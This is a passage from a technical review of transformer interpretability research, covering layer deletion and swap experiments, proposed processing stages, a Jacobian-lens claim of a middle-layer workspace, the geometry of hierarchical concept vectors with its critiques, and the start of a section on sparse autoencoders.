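*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* appears to be the first paper to repeat the deletion experiment on transformers. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer caused a barely perceptible rise in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Veit and colleagues had also found the first layer exceptionally important in ResNets.

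Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, tested four GPT-2 models and four Pythia models, with 12 to 48 layers, on a million tokens of text. They deleted layers one at a time by letting the stream skip them, and in separate runs swapped each pair of adjacent layers. Among other measures, they recorded how often the altered model's top prediction matched the original's. The altered models retained 72 to 95% of the original accuracy without retraining, and models with more layers were more robust.

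In the middle layers, swaps did less harm than deletions. Lad and colleagues take this as evidence that some of a model's operations give the same result in either order, though they call for further experiments. The swap formula predicts the same pattern for any two small updates. The advantage of deeper models needs no special explanation either. GPT-2 XL spreads 1.5 billion parameters over 48 layers, while the Pythia model of similar size uses 24, so deleting one Pythia layer removes about twice as much of the model. Training with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, probably also gave the GPT-2 models some extra redundancy.

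The main experiments don't include untrained networks, so the theory is the only baseline. It explains the middle layers well but the ends of the stack only partly. Deleting or swapping the first layer made the models extremely uncertain about the next word. The first update is added to a residual stream that is still small, so it should matter more than most. In Pythia, there is also a more specific reason. Attention and the MLP run in parallel, so the first MLP receives only the current token, and Lad and colleagues therefore regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding table. Without it, the second layer receives inputs unlike any in its training.

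Swapping the last two layers was just as damaging in Pythia, but GPT-2 mostly kept its predictions. If the residual stream only grew in norm with depth, the last layers would be the safest to disturb. Training must therefore have given Pythia's last layers an unusually strong role. This fits the finding that MLP outputs were largest in the final layers across 11 models.

These experiments only test the order of neighbouring layers, because a swap moves each layer by one place. A model could have long, distinct stages and still perform well after a swap, as long as neighbouring layers within a stage do similar work.

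### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine their results with earlier work and propose that models go through four stages. They warn that the boundaries are fuzzy, that stages can overlap, and that averages over many tokens hide how a model processes any particular kind of token.

In the opening stage, detokenization, a model joins fragments into words and names. Attention heads in the early layers give a larger share of their attention to the previous five tokens than heads in later layers do. Nothing in the design makes attention more local in layer 2 than in layer 20, so the model must have learned this difference. One head near the bottom of a Pythia model carries information from the first pieces of a four-token word to its last piece. It is less surprising that this stage comes first, since a model has to assemble a word before it can look up what the word means.

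The evidence for the next stage, feature engineering, comes largely from probing and from studies that edit facts in a model, and the probing results have the weaknesses described earlier. Lad and colleagues also use the logit lens, which applies the model's output matrix to the stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The resulting prediction barely approaches the final one through roughly the first half of the model, then approaches it quickly.

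Some of this convergence is automatic, because the lens has to agree with the model at the last layer and, since updates are small, nearly agree just below it. But in a random stack with equal updates, the stream at the halfway point already has a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the final stream, so the lens would approach the final prediction early and steadily. The stack therefore doesn't explain the flat first half, but a limitation of the lens might. The logit lens assumes that a word has the same direction in every layer, which Gurnee and colleagues consider reasonable in late layers and increasingly wrong in earlier ones. In the first half, the model may have no prediction yet, or it may have one in a form the lens can't decode.

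The case for a third stage, prediction ensembling, is stronger because it uses the weights directly. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the output matrix shows which words the neuron makes more or less likely. A prediction neuron sharply raises the scores of a few words, and a suppression neuron sharply lowers a few. In all 11 models, prediction neurons begin to appear around the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way up. Random weights would produce hardly any such neurons at any depth. The design also allows prediction neurons in the first half, since the stream would carry their contributions to the end. The model learned to place them late, which makes sense because most of the evidence about the next word isn't available earlier. Neurons in the first half could still favour particular words through their effects on later layers, which this measurement would miss.

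"Ensembling" is the idea that the model combines the outputs of many such neurons to predict the next word. To test this, Lad and colleagues trained probes to predict whether the next token would be "ing". Probes that used several neurons beat every probe that used only one. This is weak evidence for ensembling, because a probe with more inputs nearly always does at least as well.

The last stage is residual sharpening. In the final layers, suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons, and Lad and colleagues suggest that the suppression neurons remove features and unlikely words that are no longer needed. The name fits some models better than others. In Pythia, uncertainty about the next word sometimes rises in the last layers, which may correct overconfidence. Still, normalisation alone would make later layers contribute shrinking shares, yet the final layers' outputs are large, so the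 layer stack alone does not explain them.

### What the second half of a deep model does

Csordás and colleagues looked for the same kind of division in much larger models, mainly the 80-layer Llama 3.1 70B. Most of their measurements used ten math word problems from GSM8K. They compared the length of each layer's update with the length of the stream. The ratio was fairly constant through the first half of the layers, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few.

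Growth of the stream can't explain that drop. In a random stack of 80 equal updates, the ratio would fall only from about 0.17 at the 35th update to 0.15 at the 45th. The direction of the updates also changed at the same point. For most of the first half, layers partly cancelled what was already in the stream, and after the middle they reinforced it. Random updates would do neither on average. Trained models pack many features into overlapping directions, so "cancelling" and "reinforcing" are loose terms, but additive layers alone would not produce the change halfway.

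Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the update of every later layer changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed the updates of many later layers. Skipping one in the second half changed later updates much less, although it affected the predicted word about as much. They conclude that the later layers refine the prediction largely independently of one another.

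That conclusion partly restates the drop in update size, because later layers all read the stream, and a layer that changes it less will also disturb them less. A more telling variant of the experiment skipped a layer only at earlier tokens and measured the effects on later ones. Such effects have to vanish at the top of any transformer, but in Llama they had nearly vanished by the middle, with about 40 layers left that could have passed the information on (a few layers at the very top were exceptions). The model has learned to use its first half for the computation that later tokens depend on.

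Csordás and colleagues found that the model did not use deeper layers for harder problems. They calculated the average depth of the layers, weighting each by its importance for later tokens. This average did not depend on the difficulty of a MATH problem or the number of steps in a multi-step factual question. In a smaller Llama with 8 billion parameters, they also replaced the residual stream at one token and layer with an average from other texts, to find up to which layer the model still needs that token. In an arithmetic problem, every number mattered until about the middle of the model, and the model did not need the numbers for later steps in deeper layers than the others.

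If the model solved such problems step by step within one pass, later steps would have to use later layers. Csordás and colleagues therefore see no sign that it combines intermediate results this way. But the steps can span very few layers. Two steps in adjacent layers would hardly change an average over 80 layers, so the result is stronger evidence against long chains of reasoning across the whole stack than against short ones.

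They also trained linear maps to predict each layer's activations in a deep Qwen model from each layer of a shallower one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, and they infer that deeper models spread the same computation over smaller steps. This evidence seems weaker than the evidence for the change at the midpoint. Both models start from the same vocabulary, change gradually, and end by predicting the same kind of text, which alone would match early layers with early ones and late with late. The best match can also be a poor one, which leaves room for differences such as the second peak that Bogdan found in a larger Llama. The extra depth does have some use, since the deeper models among 132 open ones generally performed better, even after a correction for other aspects of scale.

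### A workspace in the middle layers

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the newest claim of a distinct band of layers in its July 2026 announcement, *A global workspace in language models*. The title refers to a theory of consciousness in which the brain's specialised processes share selected information through a common workspace. In the full paper, Gurnee and colleagues argue that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has something similar in its middle layers: a small set of representations that the model can put into words, reason with and pass to many other computations.

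They find these representations with the Jacobian lens. For each layer $l$ they compute

$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial x_{l,t}}\right]$$

$J_l$ is the average effect, over a thousand prompts, that a small change at token $t$ in layer $l$ has on the final stream at the same or any later token $t'$. Multiplying the stream by $J_l$ and then by the output matrix gives a list of words that the current activations would, in general, make the model more likely to say. For the question about legs, "spider" appears in the lists from the middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer.

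The lens gave mostly noise in the first third of the model. Between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth, it gave words for abstract content that often persisted from one token to the next. After that, it mainly gave the next word. Several statistics changed at about the same depths, including how strongly the lens favoured a few words over the rest and how similar the lens directions were between layers.

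Some of this pattern comes from the lens. No layers follow the last one, so $J_l$ there reduces to a multiple of the identity matrix, and the Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens, which has to show the next word. The early boundary is suspect because the lens averages over contexts. If a direction in layer 5 makes "spider" more likely in half of all contexts and less likely in the other half, the average effect is zero, and the lens finds nothing even though the model uses the direction in both. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that the lens favours directions whose effects grow across layers, stay about the same from token to token and are consistent between contexts.

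Gurnee and colleagues raised the same doubt and tested the early boundary without the lens. They took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and completed them with a blend of the embeddings for two countries. They then measured how close the activations at each layer were to those for each country. In the early layers, a 60:40 blend put the activations at roughly a 60:40 position between the two. From about layer 38 (on a scale of 100), the activations sat near one country or the other and switched abruptly as the blend changed. Small additive updates do not produce such a switch by themselves, so the model has learned to settle on one reading. This is good evidence that something changes near that depth, but the change could be, say, the completion of word recognition rather than the opening of a workspace.

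Most of the paper's other controls compare directions within the middle layers, so they are stronger evidence for a special set of representations than for a special set of layers. In one, the researchers built a vector for an unspoken intermediate concept without using the lens, then split it into a part that lens directions can express and a remainder. The first part held only about 10 to 15% of the variance. Replacing it with the matching part of another concept's vector changed the answer to fit the new concept in 61% of trials, while replacing the remainder did so in 28%. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering through the lens directions, the 28% fell to 6%.

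Another result is harder to separate from the method. In the middle of the model, the next MLP amplified lens directions about ten times as much as random ones. Gurnee and colleagues see this as a sign that the model broadcasts what these directions represent. But the bias that Ostrow and colleagues describe would probably lead this lens to pick out strongly amplified directions even if the model did not broadcast their contents.

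The two-step questions provide the most direct evidence about layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the stream changed the top answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such questions, the same kind of replacement worked 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Replacing the intermediate concept took effect earlier than replacing the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the vector for "spider" simply contained some of the vector for "8", both replacements should have worked at the same depth. In the larger Claude Opus 4.5, the lens also showed the steps of (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, with 21 first, then 42 and finally 49 near the top. Patching experiments, which transfer activations from one run to another, confirmed the depths.

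Any transformer would have to carry out these steps in this order. The experiments also show that Claude goes through the intermediate results, separated by several layers. Csordás and colleagues did not find this in Llama. The difference may come from the models or from the measurements, since an average over layers would miss a sequence that the lens can show number by number.

An independent replication only partly succeeded. Nanda and two students built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B and found blocks of similar layers, but the blocks were less clearly separated. The middle looked more like two or three overlapping bands, for a total of four or five. The arithmetic result did not replicate, which Nanda says could be due to a mistake or a weaker model. On two-step facts, replacing the answer always worked better than replacing the intermediate concept, possibly because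 the questions were too easy and used pairs like France and Paris. Nanda still finds the evidence for some kind of working memory in Claude convincing, but doubts that all of its detailed properties will carry over to other models.

The case for a working memory is therefore stronger than that for a single band of layers with sharp edges. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) examines whether the band still appears in models that run the same layers repeatedly, so that the same weights are used at several depths.

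## Concept taxonomies in the geometry of representations

The best-known evidence for a concept taxonomy comes from the output matrix rather than the layers. Each token has a row in this matrix, called its unembedding vector, and the model computes the token's score as the dot product of that row with the final vector in the residual stream. The row for "robin" is the same in every sentence, which makes the geometry easy to measure, but also means that a taxonomy in these rows may depend little on what the layers compute.

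### A vector for "animal"

Park, Choe and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, treat a concept as a set of words. "Animal" is the set of all tokens that name animals, and "bird" is a subset of it. They define a concept's vector by its effect on the model's predictions. Adding the animal vector to the final stream should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of one animal against another, or of French against English.

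This requirement settles most of the geometry. Let $g(y)$ be the unembedding vector of word $y$, and $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ the concept vector. Adding $\ell_{\text{animal}}$ to the stream changes the log odds between two words by

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot \big(g(y_1) - g(y_0)\big)$$

The change has to be zero for any pair of animals, such as "dog" and "cat", so all words that name animals have the same dot product with $\ell_{\text{animal}}$. With a suitable choice of origin, all other words have a dot product of zero. Park and colleagues expect this to hold only approximately in a real model.

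Now take the difference $\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}$, which separates birds from other animals. Moving along the animal vector must not change those odds either, and it follows that

$$(\ell_{\text{bird}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) \cdot \ell_{\text{animal}} = 0$$

The vector for "bird" is therefore the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular part. "Mammal" has the same animal part and a different perpendicular part, and each further level of the taxonomy adds another perpendicular part. The vectors for a set of alternatives, such as mammal, bird and fish, are the corners of a polytope, which is a triangle for three alternatives and a tetrahedron for four.

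Right angles depend on the coordinates, however, and training does not fix the coordinates. If one stretches all the unembedding vectors along some axis and shrinks the stream along the same axis, every prediction stays the same, but the angles between words change. Park and colleagues choose their coordinates by whitening:

$$g(y) = \text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1/2}\,\big(\gamma(y) - \mathbb{E}[\gamma]\big)$$

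Here $\gamma(y)$ is the original unembedding vector, $\mathbb{E}[\gamma]$ is the average over the vocabulary, and $\text{Cov}(\gamma)$ is the matrix of variances and correlations between dimensions. After whitening, the vocabulary's vectors vary equally in every direction. When Park and colleagues subtracted the average without rescaling, the predicted right angles did not appear.

### The tests on WordNet

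WordNet is a database that arranges English words from general to specific, with "bird" under "animal" and "owl" under "bird". Park and colleagues took 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from it, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. Gemma-2B has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions. They got largely the same results with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

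They estimated a concept's vector by looking for a direction on which the concept's words have a high average score, with nearly equal scores across words. They fitted this direction to 70% of the words and tested it on the other 30%. On a scale where the theory predicts 1 for members and 0 for everything else, the held-out members scored close to 1 and random words close to 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words and repeated the procedure, the held-out members scored close to 0.

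Related concepts also had similar vectors. The vectors for "mammal" and "bird" had a substantial cosine similarity, as expected if both contain a component for "animal". After shuffling, the vectors for such sibling concepts were roughly perpendicular. Only pairs in which one concept contains the other still had similar vectors, because those vectors came partly from the same words.

Park and colleagues also added to the stream the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal". The log odds of animal words against plant words rose by 5.13 on average, while the log odds of reptiles against mammals changed by only −0.06. This result restates the geometry, even though the test looks like an intervention, because the change in log odds is just the dot product given above, whatever text the model is reading. The vectors were also fitted to all the words, with none held out. The average of −0.06 has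 a standard deviation of 1.22, so for a typical pair of one mammal and one reptile, the odds still shifted by a factor of about three in one direction or the other.

### Bleggs, toasters and untrained matrices

In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged a 2024 workshop version of this work by running its code on categories that should not form a taxonomy. They made up five categories of about a hundred unrelated words each, one of which included "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine". The plots showed the same right angles as those for animals, and the categories formed the same polytopes. Words for joy were also roughly perpendicular to the vector for sadness, although one might expect them to point the opposite way. The same geometry appeared with a random unembedding matrix, so it does not require a trained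 model.

They explain this with a vocabulary of six tokens, a to f, in a space of six dimensions. Whitening makes the six vectors perpendicular to one another, whatever they were before. (Subtracting the average makes this slightly inexact, but it does not affect the result.) Let each token be 1 on its own axis and 0 on the others. Now declare that a, b and c are "bleggs" and the rest are "rubes", and that a is a special kind of blegg called a "lant". The vector that gives every blegg the same score and every rube zero is the average of the three bleggs:

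$$\ell_{\text{blegg}} = \left(\tfrac13, \tfrac13, \tfrac13, 0, 0, 0\right), \qquad \ell_{\text{lant}} = (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0)$$

The difference between them is $\left(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13, 0, 0, 0\right)$, and its dot product with $\ell_{\text{blegg}}$ is

$$\tfrac29 - \tfrac19 - \tfrac19 = 0$$

Park and colleagues predict exactly this relation for birds and animals, but the categories here are arbitrary. Any other nested grouping of the six letters would have worked equally well.

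Gemma has far more tokens than dimensions, so whitening can't make all of its vectors perpendicular. It doesn't have to. The cosine between two random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For $d = 2048$ this is about 0.022, which corresponds to an angle a little more than one degree from a right angle. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the predicted relations should hold approximately by default, and that a measured angle counts as a finding only if it is clearly closer to a right angle than this.

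The polytopes are uninformative for a similar reason. Three points form a triangle unless they lie on a line, and random points in 2,048 dimensions practically never do. Park and colleagues note that their definition covers even unnatural sets such as "dog", "sandwich" and "running". The tight clusters of words at the corners are also uninformative when the plot shows the same words that were used to fit the vectors. With a hundred vectors in 2,048 dimensions, one can nearly always find a direction on which all of them score the same. As a commenter on the article noted, the mammal words are also used to fit the animal vector, so they will land in the "mammal and animal" corner of the plot regardless of their meaning.

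The result for joy and sadness is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. In the theory, a concept vector measures membership, so every word outside the concept should score zero. That includes joy words when the concept is sadness. It also includes unrelated words such as "submarine", so the test can't distinguish opposites from unrelated concepts and reveals little about how a model arranges emotions.

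### Which controls the published version has

The version of the paper that appeared in 2025 takes up the problem of high dimensions directly. Park and colleagues replaced each concept's parent with a randomly chosen concept and found cosines far from zero, which they take as a sign that the right angles are not just a byproduct of the dimension. That inference doesn't hold. Suppose the child $c$ and the random parent $p$ are unrelated vectors of equal length, so that $c \cdot p = 0$. Then

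$$\cos(c - p,\, p) = \frac{-\lVert p \rVert^2}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert p \rVert^2} \approx -0.71$$

The subtraction puts a negative copy of the parent into the difference, so even unrelated vectors would pass this control. The control does establish that a true child has to contain its parent's vector in some form. The blegg example shows how that can happen without any shared meaning, because the parent's words include the child's.

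Park and colleagues recognise this second problem, and derive the same result for random vectors in an appendix. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors and used all the words, the cosines stayed near zero. They then drew a separate random 70% of the words for each concept, so the parent's words no longer included all of the child's. The cosines for the shuffled vectors moved to about −0.2, while those for the real vectors stayed near zero. The shuffled result is close to the −0.24 expected for random vectors when the child is half the size of its parent.

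This control answers part of the objection. The results for real categories hold up under sampling because the members of each category resemble one another. If all bird words share a component, any large sample of them has nearly the same average. Training has evidently grouped the words of a category together. The evidence for an exactly perpendicular arrangement is weaker, because the fitting method already looks for an animal direction on which all animals, including birds, score about the same.

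The paper's strongest results don't depend on a cosine of zero. A vector fitted to some birds can be used to identify other birds, and sibling concepts have similar vectors. Neither result appears with shuffled vectors, and neither should appear with unrelated things such as toasters and penguins, since the position of one doesn't help predict the position of the other.

### A taxonomy from word counts

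Comparing with shuffled vectors can't show whether word statistics alone would produce the pattern. To test this, Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, compare with word2vec, a simpler method from 2013 that has no layers and gives each word a single vector based on the words around it.

The geometry of word2vec depends on a table of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict:

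$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac12\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)}$$

$P_{ij}$ is the probability that words $i$ and $j$ appear near each other, and $P_i$ is the overall frequency of word $i$. The entry is 0 for words that appear together as often as chance predicts, and 1 for words that appear together three times that often. Nava and Wyart built the table from English Wikipedia, counting words up to 16 places apart and giving nearer pairs more weight. They then computed word2vec-style vectors directly from the table instead of training a word2vec model.

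Words that are closer together in WordNet occurred together more often. Each additional step between two words in the tree multiplied the average co-occurrence value by roughly 0.29. The decline also appeared when the comparison was limited to pairs whose nearest common ancestor was at the same level of the tree. Individual pairs deviate from this pattern, but the theory requires it to hold only on average.

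To see what follows, take a tree of seven words. "Organism" stands at the top, with "plant" and "animal" below it. "Flower" and "tree" are under "plant", and "bird" and "fish" are under "animal". For round numbers, let the entry for two words $d$ steps apart be

$$f(d) = 2^{-d}$$

A word paired with itself gets 1, "plant" and "flower" get 0.5, "flower" and "tree" get 0.25, and "flower" and "bird" get 0.0625.

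The coordinates of the word vectors come from the eigenvectors of this table. An eigenvector gives each word a number such that multiplying by the table only rescales the whole list. The factor is its eigenvalue, and the larger the eigenvalue, the further the vectors spread in that direction. Try a list that puts +1 on the three plant words, −1 on the three animal words and 0 on "organism". The row for "plant" gives

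$$1 + 0.5 + 0.5 - 0.25 - 0.125 - 0.125 = 1.5$$

and the row for "flower" gives

$$0.5 + 1 + 0.25 - 0.125 - 0.0625 - 0.0625 = 1.5$$

The animal words give −1.5 and "organism" gives 0, so the list is an eigenvector with an eigenvalue of 1.5. A list with +1 on "flower", −1 on "tree" and 0 elsewhere gives 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The top of the full set is as follows:

| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | flower | tree | animal | bird | fish |
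|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.64 | 1 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The direction with the largest eigenvalue is one that all seven words share. The next direction separates plants from animals, and later ones separate the words within each group. The two finer splits have equal eigenvalues, so any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, and real data may show a blend. The coarse split has a larger eigenvalue than the finer ones because it has more related words on each side, and their entries add together. For "flower", the entries for "plant" and "tree" add to the total, while those for the distant animals subtract only a little. If every pair of different words had the same entry, all the splits would have the same eigenvalue, and the coarse split would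 not come before the finer ones.

Nava and Wyart prove that this holds for any perfectly regular tree as long as the entries are positive and shrink with distance. All the words have the same sign on the leading direction, and among the main splits, those higher in the tree never have smaller eigenvalues than those lower down. This result ranks the splits by eigenvalue in a finished set of vectors, not by when a model learns the distinctions during training.

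### From word2vec to Gemma

To test the prediction, Nava and Wyart drew subtrees of 15 words from WordNet, with two branches at every fork and up to 5,000 subtrees for each starting concept. They compared the top $k$ directions predicted by the theory with the top $k$ directions in the actual vectors:

$$g(k) = \frac{1}{k}\,\lVert U_k^\top V_k \rVert_F^2$$

The columns of $U_k$ and $V_k$ are the two sets of directions, and the score is 1 if they span the same space. A random set of directions would score $k/15$ on average. Because the score compares whole spaces, it isn't affected if the data blend splits of equal size.

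The word2vec vectors matched the prediction much better than vectors that Nava and Wyart had shuffled across the vocabulary. The whitened unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B, which were not used to fit the theory, also matched it much better than shuffled vectors. A stricter baseline kept the same 15 vectors in each subtree and only rearranged them among the positions. The real arrangement still scored higher, which rules out the possibility that any set of related words would match. Only 21 concepts had enough descendants for trees of this size, but 144 had enough for trees of seven words, and most of those also beat the stricter baseline.

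Whitening doesn't rule out such an order, because it equalises the spread in all directions only for the vocabulary of 256,000 tokens as a whole, and 15 words from one branch can still spread unevenly. The match also held without whitening, unlike the right angles that Park and colleagues measured.

Nava and Wyart then applied the right-angle test to artificial vectors computed only from WordNet distances and the fitted rate of decline. The difference between child and parent was nearly perpendicular to the parent, as it is in Gemma. It was not exactly perpendicular even though these vectors contain no noise, so small deviations in a real model need not be errors around an exact right angle. Random parents again gave cosines far from zero, but this adds little for the reason given above.

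The theory covers a limited part of what a language model does. The study included only words with one clear sense, so the theory doesn't apply to a word like "bat", which a model has to interpret from context. Each word also had to be a single token in Gemma. The proof concerns word2vec, and nobody has derived the same result for the training of a transformer. In activations from the middle layer of Gemma and of a small Llama model, the match was still better than the baselines but much weaker than for the unembedding vectors. The prompts for this test were single words such as "Cat", so it is hard to say whether the taxonomy is fainter in the middle layers or takes another form.

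### Whether the two criticisms agree

Golechha and colleagues think the published pattern is close to meaningless because it turns up everywhere. Nava and Wyart call hierarchical geometry real and robust, and dispute only its cause. The two positions are compatible if one treats the right angles and the order of the splits as separate tests. Right angles are a weak test because they also appear with nonsense categories, in an untrained matrix, and in vectors built from word counts. The order from coarse to fine is a stronger test because shuffled vectors don't show it, even when they come from the same 15 words.

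Passing the stronger test still doesn't require a transformer. High dimensions and whitening explain most of the right angles in a concept taxonomy, and word statistics explain most of the rest. The taxonomy is not strictly an artifact, because the model learned it from text, but it is the simplest kind of learned structure.

Nava and Wyart say that function does not drive this organisation, even if the organisation may be useful, but their results support a more modest claim. Word counts are sufficient to produce the pattern in word2vec. Gemma shows a similar pattern, but other factors could also contribute to it there. Since the taxonomy and the word counts agree in ordinary text, both explanations predict the same geometry. Separating them would require training text in which they disagree, for example text where "robin" appears mostly alongside "hammer" but the sentences still make clear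 that robins are birds.

The practical lesson Park and colleagues draw doesn't depend on this dispute. If the vectors for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" overlap as heavily as they found, methods that look for a separate direction for each concept, such as sparse autoencoders, may have trouble telling these concepts apart.

### Parents and children in the hidden layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, studied the residual stream because unembedding vectors can't represent multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth" and don't show what a model does with a concept while it processes a sentence. They used trees of places, people, organisations, organisms and research topics, and kept only the relations that a model could identify in a multiple-choice test.

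Their method approximates the step from child to parent with a linear map. Given a prompt like "Osaka is part of", let $s$ be the stream at the last token of "Osaka" in a fairly early layer (layer 12 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B). The map predicts the representation of "Japan" in a later layer, here layer 21:

$$R(s) = Ws + b$$

$W$ is the Jacobian of the computation between the two layers, averaged over eight examples. Sakata and colleagues estimated a separate map for each kind of tree and each level, such as one from cities to countries and another from countries to regions. Running a map backwards from "Japan" gives a direction in the earlier layer that represents being part of Japan.

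Each new city was assigned to the country whose direction had the largest dot product with the city's activations. The maps were fitted and tested on different branches. For places, they were fitted on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested on Asia and Africa. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy ranged from 0.52 for research topics to 0.93 for organisations. An ordinary linear classifier reached 0.36 and 0.72 respectively, even though its training data included some of the test branches.

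The interventions are the more valuable part. At every layer, Sakata and colleagues subtracted the direction for the true parent and added the direction for another, and counted a success if the new parent became more probable than the old one. This changed the model's answer for Silvassa, a town in India, to Japan, but failed to change its answer for LeBron James from basketball player to tennis player. In Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate ranged from 35% for research topics to 67% for places, and the classifier's directions did worse in every domain. Success did not improve with model size, and in Qwen3 14B, the largest of the four models, the intervention worked for only 12% of organisms, although the maps could still identify the parent fairly well. The probes for tree distance and bracket depth showed a similar gap between reading a property and controlling it.

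The successful interventions show that Llama's answer depends on these directions, which no result about unembedding vectors could show. But a flat list of countries would also allow a city's country to be changed, so the interventions don't establish that the model stores a nested tree. One could test for nesting by checking whether moving Silvassa to Japan also moves it to Eastern Asia, without a second intervention. The maps' errors suggest that assignments at different levels can be inconsistent. The maps placed the Chinese city of Leping in India but in the region of Eastern Asia, and they placed the dolphin correctly among the cetaceans but then among the fish.

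The maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues limited them to roughly 150 to 250 dimensions, out of three to five thousand in the stream. Maps from one domain often remained fairly accurate in another, but the interventions rarely transferred. Different directions evidently control answers about athletes and answers about countries, which is evidence against a single mechanism for "is a kind of".

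Sakata and colleagues nevertheless argue that the different domains have the same overall shape. They compared clouds of concept vectors using a topological method that records how points merge into clusters and loops at increasingly coarse scales. The average distance between two of their domains was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between one of their domains and a collection of ordinary nouns. But Sakata and colleagues had put the concept vectors through the inverted maps, averaged them and scaled them to equal length, while the nouns came straight from the stream. That treatment alone could make the concept vectors resemble one another. Putting the nouns through the same steps would make the comparison much more convincing.

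Word statistics may also be the source of the relation here. "Osaka" occurs near "Japan" in text, so the model could place the two in related positions without representing that Osaka is in Japan. The interventions show that the relation has a causal role in the model, but not how it arose.

### Emotion trees from output probabilities

Researchers can also look for a taxonomy in a model's outputs, without examining its internal representations. In *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models*, Okawa, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write 5,000 short descriptions of emotional situations. They added the words "The emotion in this sentence is" to each and recorded the probabilities that various Llama models gave to 135 emotion words.

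If $Y_{na}$ is the probability of emotion $a$ after situation $n$, the overlap between two emotions is

$$C_{ab} = \sum_n Y_{na}\,Y_{nb}$$

Emotion $b$ becomes the parent of $a$ when two conditions hold:

$$\frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}} > t \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ib}} < \frac{C_{ab}}{\sum_i C_{ai}}$$

The method treats joy as a more general emotion than optimism because a model often predicts "joy" when it predicts "optimism", but less often the other way round. Suppose the overlap between them is 4, the total for optimism is 10 and the total for joy is 100. The overlap is then 40% of optimism's total but only 4% of joy's. With a threshold $t$ of 0.3, joy becomes the parent of optimism.

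GPT-2 produced no meaningful tree of emotions. Among Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the larger models produced larger and deeper trees, and this did not depend on the exact threshold. Emotions under the same parent mostly belonged to the same group in a classification that psychologists made in 1987 from people's judgements.

The groups in this result are more convincing than the hierarchy. In the second condition for choosing parents, the overlap appears on both sides and cancels out, so the condition only requires the parent to have the larger total. If two words overlap enough, the procedure therefore always places the one that the model uses more readily across all situations above the other. "Joy" may be above "optimism" because it is more general, or only because it is more common. Because a parent's total is always larger than its child's, the links can never form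 a circle, and the procedure gives an ordered hierarchy whatever the probabilities are.

The growth with size may also have a simpler explanation. The procedure includes only emotions whose overlap passes the threshold, and Okawa and colleagues measure complexity by summing the depths of all the words in the tree. A model that uses a wider range of emotion words, or concentrates its probability on fewer of them at a time, could therefore get a bigger tree without organising emotions in more levels. Another language model also generated the situations, and it may tend to put certain feelings together.

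In a separate experiment, the largest Llama named the intended emotion in 15.2% of cases, but in 87.1% it chose a word from the correct group out of six broad ones. This is consistent with a taxonomy of emotions, although any sensible grouping of near-synonyms would also raise the score. Shuffling each word's probabilities among the situations would give a useful baseline for the trees. It would keep common words common but break the links between particular emotions, so any levels that remained would come from word frequency.

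## Hierarchies of features found by sparse autoencoders

Park and colleagues started from WordNet to look for a concept taxonomy, and Okawa and colleagues started from a list of emotion words. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't need a predefined set of concepts. It learns a dictionary of directions from a model's activations, and researchers work out afterwards what each direction represents. Larger dictionaries tend to contain narrower concepts, so comparing dictionaries of different sizes gives an apparent hierarchy that researchers didn't specify, but the training objective favours some hierarchies over others and can produce one where the model has none.

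### Reconstruction and sparsity

An SAE has two parts. An encoder turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of numbers $f$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in $f$ is the activation of one unit, called a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction. The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, which leaves most latents inactive. An SAE has many more latents than its input has dimensions. For example, the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B has 2,304 dimensions, and common SAEs for it have about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

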